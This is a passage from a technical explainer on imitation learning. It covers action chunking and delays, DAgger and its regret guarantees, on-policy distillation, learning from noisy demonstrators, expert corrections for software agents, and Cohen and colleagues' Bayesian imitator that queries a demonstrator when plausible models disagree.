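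They trained imitators on human demonstrations in two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks, Libero and Robomimic. Libero-90 has 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The table gives each method's percentage of successful attempts at its best delay or chunk length.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
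| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay beat chunking on Libero-90, which is strong evidence that the improvement there didn't require making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that older observations help because the imitator has had less time to drift away from the demonstrator's states. They prove that in some smooth, deterministic systems an ordinary policy's loss can grow as 2^T, while chunks or delays of k steps limit the growth to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 5, the factor drops from about a million to 1,296. The limit for chunks and delays requires the imitator to predict the demonstrator's actions accurately several steps ahead.

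A fixed delay did worse than chunking on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to a chunked policy learning to predict each action from many different delays, much like a group of separate predictors. Choosing the delay at random at every step closed most of the gap. Using several separately trained networks raised success on Transport to 41.5 per cent. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 attempts per method, random delays matched or beat chunking, while a fixed delay generally did worse than chunking.

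All these tests used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies did not perform as well as chunking. Keeping consecutive actions consistent may matter more at that speed, because a human demonstrator doesn't make 50 separate decisions per second.

The human demonstrators also paused, for example after gripping a drawer handle. An imitator that sees only the present can't tell how long it has already waited. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this limitation is the main reason chunking helps. The limitation is a form of misspecification, since an imitator with a short memory cannot represent a demonstrator who relies on a longer one.

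They trained imitators to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number in all four simulated tasks. With scripted demonstrators that used only information available to the imitator, looking again after every action worked best. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the scripted demonstrator in a furniture-assembly task, success was again highest at an intermediate number.

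Zeng and colleagues used a variant of DAgger to test the rival explanation, that chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If so, correcting the imitator's mistakes should make short chunks work better relative to long ones. They started with imitators trained on 200 scripted demonstrations of the assembly task. For each failed run, a person chose the moment to intervene, and the demonstrator took control from there. They added 40 of these corrections in each of three rounds. The best chunk length became slightly shorter when the demonstrator needed no memory, but did not noticeably change when the demonstrator needed memory. In the runs with memory, the imitator kept repeating alignment movements without moving on.

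This test doesn't rule out compounding error as a cause. The corrections came from a demonstrator with the same hidden memory, so they may have reinforced the imitator's confusion. With only 100 demonstrations, even an imitator of the memoryless demonstrator did best with chunks of four actions. Zhang and colleagues also found that chunking helped on Tool Hang with a deterministic demonstrator that used no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set there may have been too small. They also suggest that, because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, discarding its failures may have made the remaining runs depend on more than the current state.

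A longer memory removed most of the need for chunking. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included pauses and hidden plans, imitators that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 per cent success. The best two-frame imitator reached 90.6 per cent, with chunks of six. On a real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a two-frame imitator succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts with chunks of eight and 50 per cent with chunks of two. An eight-frame imitator succeeded in 60 per cent with chunks of eight and 90 per cent with chunks of two. Each robot figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two best settings, 53 to 89 and 70 to 97, overlap considerably.

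## DAgger: asking the demonstrator about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to lower the imitator's error rate on its own states, which behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled.

### How the algorithm works

DAgger runs for N rounds. In round 1 the demonstrator usually drives, and the imitator trains on her recordings, exactly as in behaviour cloning. Every later round has the same four steps:

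1. The current policy drives for one or more runs.
2. The demonstrator labels each state it visited with the action she would have taken there. The program only records this action. The car doesn't carry it out.
3. The program adds the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, the program tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

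Ross and colleagues also let the demonstrator share the driving. In round i, the car executes her action with probability β_i at each step and the imitator's action otherwise. She labels every state either way. The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Another halves β each round, giving 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The theory only requires the average of the β values to approach 0 as the number of rounds grows.

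We can illustrate DAgger with two rounds on the road with a centre and an edge. In round 1, the demonstrator drives 1,000 steps and never leaves the centre, so the data are 1,000 examples of going straight. The imitator trained on them makes mistakes on 1 per cent of its steps in the centre and 90 per cent of its steps on the edge, as before.

In round 2, with β = 0, the imitator drives 1,100 steps and spends about 100 of them on the edge. The demonstrator labels those 100 states "steer back" and the rest "straight on". The collection now holds 2,100 examples, including 100 of steering back, which she never had occasion to show. Suppose the retrained imitator gets back from the edge nine times in ten. It then spends one step in 91 on the edge instead of one in 11, and its error rate on its own states drops from 9 per cent to 1.1 per cent, even though it steers no better in the centre.

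With β = 0.5 in round 2, the car would leave the centre half as often and return sooner, so only about ten of the 1,100 states would be on the edge. Sharing the driving gives the learner fewer examples of recovery here. Sharing can help when an early policy is so bad that it gets stuck and keeps producing the same useless state.

### No-regret learning

Each new policy visits different states, so the data keep changing as the imitator learns. Ross and colleagues handled this with online learning theory, in which a learner picks a policy in each round and only then finds out its loss. The losses can change in any way between rounds, and an adversary may even choose them.

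Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss that policy π would have on the states from round i, and let π_i be the policy the learner picked for that round. The learner's average regret is how much worse it did than the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

average regret = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π).

Suppose the learner's policies had error rates of 9, 3, 2 and 2 per cent over four rounds, an average of 4 per cent. If the best single policy would have averaged 1 per cent on the same four sets of states, the average regret is 3 percentage points. A learning method is no-regret if it guarantees that the average regret is at most some γ_N that shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds N grows.

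DAgger's training step picks whichever policy does best on all the data so far, a strategy known as follow-the-leader, which can fail. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and in the first round A loses 0.5 and B loses nothing. B then loses 1 in the second round, A loses 1 in the third, and they keep alternating. From the second round on, the leader is always the policy about to lose 1, so the learner loses 1 every round. Either policy on its own would have lost only about 0.5 per round on average.

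Ross and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards around its minimum at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The squared error they used for steering, with a small penalty on large weights, is strongly convex. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so the best policy changes less each time, and γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N.

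### From low regret to a good policy

Suppose the imitator chooses every action. Then the states in round i are the ones π_i reached, so ℓ_i(π_i) is its error rate on its own states. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on all the collected data. By the definition of regret, the policies' error rates on their own states average at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy does no worse than this average, so its error rate on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

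This argument doesn't require the policies to improve steadily or the distribution of states they visit to converge. It doesn't establish which policy is good, so DAgger tests them all at the end. Picking one at random for each run gives the same guarantee on average.

Putting this error rate into the uTε′ bound, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

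Since γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, the regret adds only a constant to the cost once the number of rounds is of order uT, ignoring logarithms. The cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as u and ε_N don't grow with T.

If the demonstrator chooses some of the actions, the collected states aren't quite the ones the imitator would reach on its own. When she acts with probability β_i at each of T steps, she takes over at least once in a run with probability at most Tβ_i, so round i is good evidence about the imitator only when β_i is well below 1/T. If T is 1,000 and β starts at 1 and halves each round, it stays above 1/1,000 for the first ten rounds, and those rounds contribute nothing to the proof. For a loss between 0 and 1, the extra error after N rounds is at most about 24/N, so it shrinks as rounds accumulate.

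All this assumes unlimited driving in each round. With a limited number of runs, the losses in the data are estimates, so Ross and colleagues add a term of √(2 ln(1/δ)/M) to the error, where M is the total number of runs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Reducing this term to 1/T for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 would take about six million runs. They expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the requirement from order T² to roughly order T. In their experiments, 20 rounds were enough.

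The guarantee is useful only if ε_N is small, which requires a single policy that does well on the states from every round, including the strange ones that bad early policies reached. The loss must also be at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator, so that a low loss implies few wrong actions. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks that engineers now train this way.

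Ross and Bagnell had proposed two interactive methods in 2010. Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step, and trains the policy for step t on the states that the earlier policies lead to. This takes T rounds, and the result can't be used until the last round is finished. SMILe starts with the demonstrator in full control and transfers a share of her control to a newly trained policy each round. If each round transfers a tenth of her remaining control, she still controls 12 per cent of the steps after 20 rounds. The finished imitator leaves her out and chooses at random among all the trained policies at each step, including the poor early ones. DAgger ends with a single policy, which needn't be random.

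### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Whenever it fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The imitator was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round of DAgger lasted one lap, and a person supplied the correct joystick position for each of the lap's images, about 1,000 in all.

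Training on extra laps again did not improve behaviour cloning. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds, and after 15 it had produced a policy that never fell off. All three methods used the same simple formula, so DAgger's improvement came from the choice of training states.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps through a stage of enemies and gaps. The demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could compute the exact consequences of each button press. The imitator received only a description of the screen and its own recent actions. Ross and colleagues measured how far the character got before dying, running out of time or finishing, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

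Behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's imitator also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those states and the imitator learned to escape. It averaged 2,980 units when the demonstrator drove only in the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that sharing control helped because the demonstrator freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied. Learning was much slower when β shrank by only a tenth each round. DAgger also beat SMILe and every SEARN setting they tried. SEARN is an earlier method that mixes policies in a similar way.

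In the handwriting task, the imitator read words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help read the next. The data contained about 6,600 words. A program that read each letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6 per cent. DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, reached 85.5 per cent, and one version of SEARN did about as well. DAgger's gain was much smaller here than in the games. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one had a limited effect.

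### What it takes to use DAgger

In the kart experiment, 20 rounds required about 20,000 labels for a single track. The demonstrator also had to label situations she hadn't chosen and wasn't controlling. When she drives, she can see at once that she has turned too sharply and correct it, but her labels don't affect the car, so she gets no such feedback on them. A planning program doesn't need that feedback, but where one exists there is less need for a human demonstrator. Later variants reduce the labelling by asking only when the imitator seems uncertain.

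DAgger also requires the imitator to make mistakes. The imitator learned from falling off the track and running into obstacles, which was possible only because it could try again in both games.

Even when mistakes are tolerable, DAgger treats every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator's choices are easy to predict, because she just goes straight. An imitator that drives off immediately could therefore have a low error rate on its own states. Here u is large and the guarantee is nearly useless.

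Their remedy is an algorithm called AggreVaTe. The imitator drives until a randomly chosen moment, tries some action, and then hands control to the demonstrator for the rest of the run. The program records the total cost from that action onwards and learns to choose actions with low recorded costs. An action that sends the car over the cliff gets a high cost, while a harmless difference in steering gets almost none. The resulting guarantee weights each mistake by its own cost instead of multiplying every mistake by the worst case, u.

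However, each cost requires a new run from the start, with the demonstrator driving to the end, and someone has to measure the cost. The costs can also be misleading. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. The demonstrator can drive the short road safely, so the costs recorded after turning onto it are low. If no policy available to the imitator can do the same, the imitator may still learn to take the short road and eventually fall off.

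### On-policy distillation

DAgger is easier to apply to text than to driving. A language model can label any number of states without fatigue, a bad draft usually harms nobody, and a program can restart from the same prompt as often as needed. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model (the imitator) writes its own answers, and a "teacher" model (the demonstrator), usually a stronger one, scores or corrects them. The state is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far.

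Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with reinforcement learning, using the example of a student that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. In reinforcement learning, the student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic slip. A demonstrator that scores every token can show where the answer went wrong.

A common score for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the imitator's. If the imitator gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the demonstrator gives it 0.01, the score is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the demonstrator gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6. On average, this training lowers the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the imitator's probabilities are from the demonstrator's, weighted toward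 tokens the imitator tends to choose. In DAgger, by contrast, the demonstrator names her own action, so the imitator can learn a correct choice that it would never have tried.

Engineers have begun to build the method into standard training software. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to the Miles training system and running a small test with two versions of the same model as demonstrator and imitator. The imitator learned to reason more briefly, as the demonstrator did, and performed as well as before, without any reward for correct answers. But Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, point out that it is still unclear when such token-by-token feedback helps and when it harms.

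### Learning from a demonstrator who slips

The popularity of on-policy distillation is puzzling because Foster and colleagues showed that querying the demonstrator can't improve the guarantee in general when her policy is among those the imitator can choose. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that noise in the demonstrator's actions explains this gap between theory and practice. Block is an author of both papers.

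They suppose that there is a clean policy π*, which we would like to imitate, but that the demonstrator follows it imperfectly:

π_η(a|s) = (1 − η)π*(a|s) + ην(a|s).

The demonstrator follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η and draws her action from some other distribution ν with probability η, the noise level. The learner aims to match the clean policy over whole runs rather than to copy her mistakes.

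When the demonstrator records a run, she also carries out her slips. An early slip can move the rest of the run to states the clean policy would never visit, and in the worst case everything recorded after it is useless. If the chance of a slip at each step, η, is 0.05 and a run has 100 steps, only 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, of the recordings contain no slip. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed grows by a factor of about (1 − η)^−(T+2), and that in some tasks no method can avoid exponential growth. For η = 0.05, the factor is about 190 for T = 100 and about 32,000 for T = 200.

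Querying her on the imitator's own runs avoids this, because the program records her answer without executing it, so a slip spoils one label and doesn't affect the next state. Sriraman and colleagues prove that their algorithm, NAIL, needs on the order of T² ln|Π|/((1 − η)²d²) runs to bring the expected squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's runs and the clean policy's below d, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. In some tasks, every interactive method needs a number of runs at least proportional to T, so the best possible rate is between T and T².

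NAIL keeps a weight for each candidate policy and acts using the weighted mixture. After each run, it computes the probability that each candidate, with the noise added, would have given the demonstrator's answers. It raises that probability to the power 1/T and multiplies the candidate's weight by the result. This is Bayes' rule with the evidence weakened so that a single run can't shift the weights too far.

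These results assume that the imitator knows both η and ν, which Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, it may be impossible to tell the clean policy from the noise. They show that the problem is solvable if the clean policy always takes the same action in the same state and the noise never gives any action a probability above ρ, with η(1 + ρ) safely below 1. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and any wrong action has a probability of at most ηρ. Since the condition makes 1 − η larger than ηρ, the right action is always the demonstrator's most likely answer. In this case the number of runs needed doesn't depend on T.

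### Testing the noise explanation

Sriraman and colleagues first trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down the running total after each one. At η = 0.2, the demonstrator replaced each digit with a random one a fifth of the time. Everything she wrote after her first wrong total was random. The chance of a fully correct recording was about 0.3 per cent, so fewer than 9,000 of the 3 million recordings for behaviour cloning would have been fully correct.

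They compared behaviour cloning with two standard versions of on-policy distillation and two versions inspired by NAIL. The main difference was that the imitator sampled each token from its probabilities in the standard versions, but always wrote its most likely token in the NAIL versions. With a clean demonstrator, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as the theory of Foster and colleagues predicts. With the noisy demonstrator, both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, and the other three methods learned nothing useful.

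So querying was not enough by itself, partly because the test was harsh. The demonstrator's answers also became random whenever the imitator had written a wrong total, so an imitator that chose tokens at random would soon ruin its own feedback. Behaviour cloning was also at a disadvantage, because it trained directly on the noisy recordings, whereas the method in the theorem corrects for a known kind of noise.

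The second test used GSM-8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The demonstrator was Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the imitator was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9.09 per cent of the problems before training. To add noise, the researchers raised the demonstrator's temperature, which makes the probabilities of different tokens more even. If one token is 81 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 3 times as likely at temperature 4. The demonstrator solved 59.89 per cent of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

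All the on-policy methods did far better than behaviour cloning at temperature 1, and the best reached about 40 per cent. At temperature 4, behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation ended at or near zero, worse than no training. The NAIL versions did better, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to the main text, only the version using reverse divergence learned anything, but according to the appendix, both versions rose above 9.09 per cent. A demonstrator who never reaches a right answer could still improve the imitator because raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely. Her individual answers therefore carry some information even when her whole solution is gibberish.

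Added noise can't explain the temperature-1 result. Misspecification is a likely cause, because the imitator was much smaller than the demonstrator and probably couldn't match its policy.

### Correcting software agents

Like drivers, language-model agents that repair software act over many steps, such as reading files, running tests and editing code. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how such agents drift away from their demonstrator. They trained imitators with 7 and 32 billion parameters on recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran each model 50 times on ten programming problems. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the imitators' distributions with the demonstrator's. The gap dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and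 then kept growing. Two sets of the demonstrator's own runs stayed close together throughout.

To correct this, they let the imitator start each task and handed control to the demonstrator at a random turn within the first 30. In one run, the imitator spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the demonstrator then found and fixed. Unlike in DAgger, the demonstrator's actions were executed, so the researchers could check the result of each run with automated tests. They kept only the successful runs and trained the imitator on the demonstrator's part of each.

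They tested the imitators on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A 32-billion-parameter imitator that initially solved 31.2 per cent reached about 34 per cent after training on 2,000 ordinary recordings, and 39.0 per cent after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary recordings. Training a similar imitator on the imitator's own part of the corrected runs as well removed nearly all the benefit, and it reached only 31.8 per cent. Some runs that passed the tests still included long loops of repeated actions, and leaving these in the training data lowered the best score from 40.0 to 36.4 per cent.

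Lauffer and colleagues note that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't extend to their method. After the handover, the demonstrator's actions determine which states come next, so the imitator gets no labels for the later states it would have reached alone. The researchers also collected the corrections from a fixed version of the imitator, so as training changed the imitator, the corrected mistakes became less typical of its new ones.

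*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. Either the demonstrator or the imitator acted at each turn, and the demonstrator acted less often as training progressed. The demonstrator labelled every turn, including those where the imitator acted. The demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the imitators had 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run.

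| Training method | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Imitator starts, demonstrator finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with shared control | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is 17 or 18 tasks at each size. With 466 tasks, chance alone can shift a score by about 2 percentage points, so neither comparison is decisive, although both favor DAgger. Reinforcement learning's low scores aren't directly comparable because it used only 293 of the training tasks, while the other methods used 2,338.

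After about 3,000 training examples, the smaller imitator solved 20 per cent of a 100-task sample with DAgger and 13 per cent with on-policy distillation. DAgger probably did better because a weak imitator working alone soon gets stuck, and the demonstrator then labels states from which the imitator can learn little. Ross and colleagues found the same problem with Mario.

Li and colleagues also measured the reverse divergence between the imitator and the demonstrator on states the imitator reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under behaviour cloning, then rose to 0.126 as training on recordings continued. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

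## A Bayesian imitator that acts only where its models agree

DAgger's imitator can make mistakes and try again in a new run. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed acts in a single run that never ends or restarts, with no separate training phase. At each step, it either chooses the action itself or has the demonstrator choose. The demonstrator makes many of the choices at first, and the imitator takes over more of them as it learns.

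The environment and the demonstrator may be random and may respond to anything in the history. For example, the demonstrator may change her habits over time or react to something that happened thousands of steps ago. The imitator only predicts her actions, so it doesn't have to learn how the environment works.

The main assumption is realizability, which means that one of the demonstrator models is correct. The collection of models must also be countable, meaning that the models can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, all computer programs that compute a policy in linear time, with the prior weight halving for each extra bit of program length.

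If the demonstrator and all the models were deterministic, the imitator could rule out a model after one wrong prediction. But a random demonstrator will sometimes do things that are unlikely even under the correct model, so the imitator has to weigh the models against each other instead.

### The four parts of a step

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
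2. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and forms the top set. If w₁, w₂, … are the ranked weights, the nth model enters the top set when w_n ≥ α(w₁ + … + w_n). The number α is the caution threshold.
3. It finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to each action, and takes that action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator and carries out the action she chooses.

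In symbols, θ = 1 − Σ min π(a|h), where the sum is over the actions a, the minimum is over the models π in the top set, and h is the history.

Unlike in DAgger, the imitator executes the demonstrator's answer, so a query provides new data and avoids a guess at the same time.

### An example with two models

Suppose the road forks and the top set contains two models. Model A gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1. Model B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest probability is 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right. The imitator therefore goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

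If model A is correct, the car goes left with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, compared with 0.9 if the demonstrator were driving. If model B is correct, the probability is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6. So the query rule doesn't reproduce her behaviour exactly while the models still disagree.

When there are only two actions, θ is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that models in the top set give to either one. It measures how much the models disagree, not how unpredictable the demonstrator is. Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, summarises the rule as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. If both models gave left a probability of 0.5, the imitator would choose at random and never query. An imitator that queried whenever it couldn't predict her action would keep querying at this fork forever, because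 no amount of data would make a random choice predictable.

Each answer changes the weights. If A and B start with equal weight, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 if she goes left, or 0.2 and 0.8 if she goes right. But θ stays at 0.3 as long as both models remain in the top set, because the weights only determine which models are in it.

The example also shows why the imitator must not treat its own actions as evidence. When it chooses for itself, it goes left six times out of seven, which resembles model A more than model B. If it updated on those choices, it would tend to settle on A even if B were correct, because on average its own actions would favour A slightly more than the demonstrator's answers favoured B.

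### How the caution threshold changes the top set

Suppose the imitator has five models with the following weights and predictions.

| Model | Posterior weight | Share of the weight down to this rank | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

The third column is the number that the imitator compares with α. For model C, it is 0.08/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.08). A smaller α admits more models, which can only lower the minimum probabilities and raise θ:

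| α | Top set | Goes left | Goes right | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | all five | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Adding model C doesn't change the query probability, because its prediction lies between those of A and B. Adding model D raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7, even though D has only 1.5 per cent of the weight. Once a model is in the top set, its prediction counts as much as that of the model with the most weight.

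The threshold also determines how long the imitator keeps querying. In the example with only A and B, both start with equal weights. If A is correct, each answer raises the log odds in favour of A by an average of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If α is 0.01, B leaves the top set when the odds pass 99 to 1. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, this takes about 20 queries, or about 70 steps at a query probability of 0.3. If α is one in a million, it takes about 60 queries, or about 200 steps.

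After that, A's probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator stops querying. It also stops learning, because it updates only on the demonstrator's answers. If an unlucky run of answers had eliminated the correct model instead, the imitator would never correct the mistake. A smaller α makes this less likely but requires more queries. If α is above 1/2, the top set never contains more than one model, so the imitator never queries and follows the model with the greatest prior weight.

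Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior weight of the true model. Designers don't know which model is true, so they have to estimate w. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it, because the answer depends on the prior.

### Why the imitator takes the lowest probability

A Bayesian would more commonly average the models' predictions or follow the model with the greatest weight. Both methods give probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves none for queries. A designer who used either would need a separate rule for when to query.

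Averaging can also lead to actions that the demonstrator would never take. Suppose the correct model gives driving off a bridge a probability of 0, while a wrong model with 30 per cent of the weight gives it a probability of 0.5. An imitator that acts on the average drives off the bridge with probability 0.15. One that follows the heaviest model is safe if that model is correct, and otherwise may drive off half the time. The lowest probability given by any model in the top set is 0 as long as the correct model is in the set, even if its weight is small. More generally, while the correct model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

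This protection can require many queries. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic models with almost equal weights. The correct one ranks last, and each of the others makes one mistake, at the step that matches its rank. If the first two methods also see the demonstrator's correct action after each step, the three methods perform as follows over 999 steps.

| Method | Expected wrong actions | Queries |
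|---|---|---|
| Follow the heaviest model | 999 | none of its own |
| Act on the average | about 6.5 | none of its own |
| Take the lowest probability (α = 0.0001) | 0 | 999 |

Following the heaviest model does so badly because each mistake eliminates only one model, and the next heaviest makes its own mistake at the next step. The average gives the wrong action a probability of only 1/1,000 at step 1, 1/999 at step 2 and so on up to 1/2 at step 999, and these probabilities add up to about 6.5. The third imitator queries at every step, because one model always disagrees with the rest, so every action's minimum probability across the models is 0. Cohen uses a case like this to explain why error bounds grow only with ln(1/w) for averaging but with 1/w for following the heaviest model. He considers it an unrealistic extreme, because in practice many wrong models would fail early and at the same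 time.

Making 6.5 errors in 999 steps would be an excellent result for a forecaster whose guesses have no consequences, but any of those errors could wreck a driver's only car. Whether the extra queries are worth it depends on how much harm a wrong action can do and how much the demonstrator's time costs.

The idea of preparing for the worst plausible model comes from the "pessimistic" agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. That agent learns from rewards, and its models are hypotheses about the environment. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of its leading models, then chooses the policy for which that value is highest. It sometimes defers to a demonstrator when her policy looks better. It aims to do at least as well as she does, so it may depart from her behaviour. The imitator receives no rewards, and it takes the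 minimum separately for each action, using the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action. In the two-model example, the minimum for left comes from model B and the minimum for right from model A.

The two designs also select their top models differently. The pessimistic agent adds models in order of weight until they cover more than a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95 per cent. If one model holds 96 per cent, that rule leaves out all the others, whereas the imitator with α = 0.01 would include a second model that held 2 per cent. If a million models have equal weight, the 95 per cent rule includes more than 950,000 of them. The imitator's top set never contains more than 1/α models, because the nth heaviest model can't hold more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

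### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the imitator with a simulation in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices about whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and an Instagram-friendly look. For each client and feature, the demonstrator answers yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A demonstrator model is therefore a list of 12 probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models, including the correct one.

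Clients quit if their recommendations stop resembling what they want. More precisely, a client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the client's own. A single "no" for a feature the client always wants is enough. Clients rarely quit when the demonstrator makes all the recommendations.

The imitator used α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, they are all in the top set when the first client asks for a restaurant. Some model gives each possible "no" a probability of 0, so the imitator never says no by itself. The only recommendation it can make without querying is four yeses, which it makes with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. It queries with probability 80/81. An imitator that acted on the average of the models would say yes to each feature with probability 2/3. With a client who insists on two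 of the features, it would omit at least one of them more than half the time and lose the client at once.

Each run had 32,768 steps. At each step, client 1 needed a recommendation with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. On the remaining five eighths of the steps, no client needed one. All the models predict that the demonstrator does nothing on those steps, so the imitator doesn't query. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client quit. Since a run includes about 12,300 recommendations, the demonstrator had to make about 4 per cent of them.

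We can roughly predict this number from α. Suppose the demonstrator says yes to some feature with probability 2/3, and a rival model differs from the correct one only in putting that probability at 1/3. Each yes halves the rival's weight relative to the correct model's, and each no doubles it. She says yes twice as often as no, so the rival's relative weight halves once every three queries on average. It takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 queries, to fall below 10⁻¹⁴, which makes about 420 queries for three clients. The real figure is probably higher because the imitator has to settle four features for each client and keeps querying until the slowest is settled. It stops querying once it has settled them all, so the demonstrator's share should be well below 4 per cent in a much longer run.

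The imitator was still learning about client 2 at step 1,000 of one run. The demonstrator's four probabilities for this client were 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so the client always wanted a Michelin star and a photogenic restaurant. Cohen and colleagues' reported weights imply that the demonstrator had answered 44 queries about this client. The table shows some of the models and the probability that each gives to the recommendation "no, yes, no, yes".

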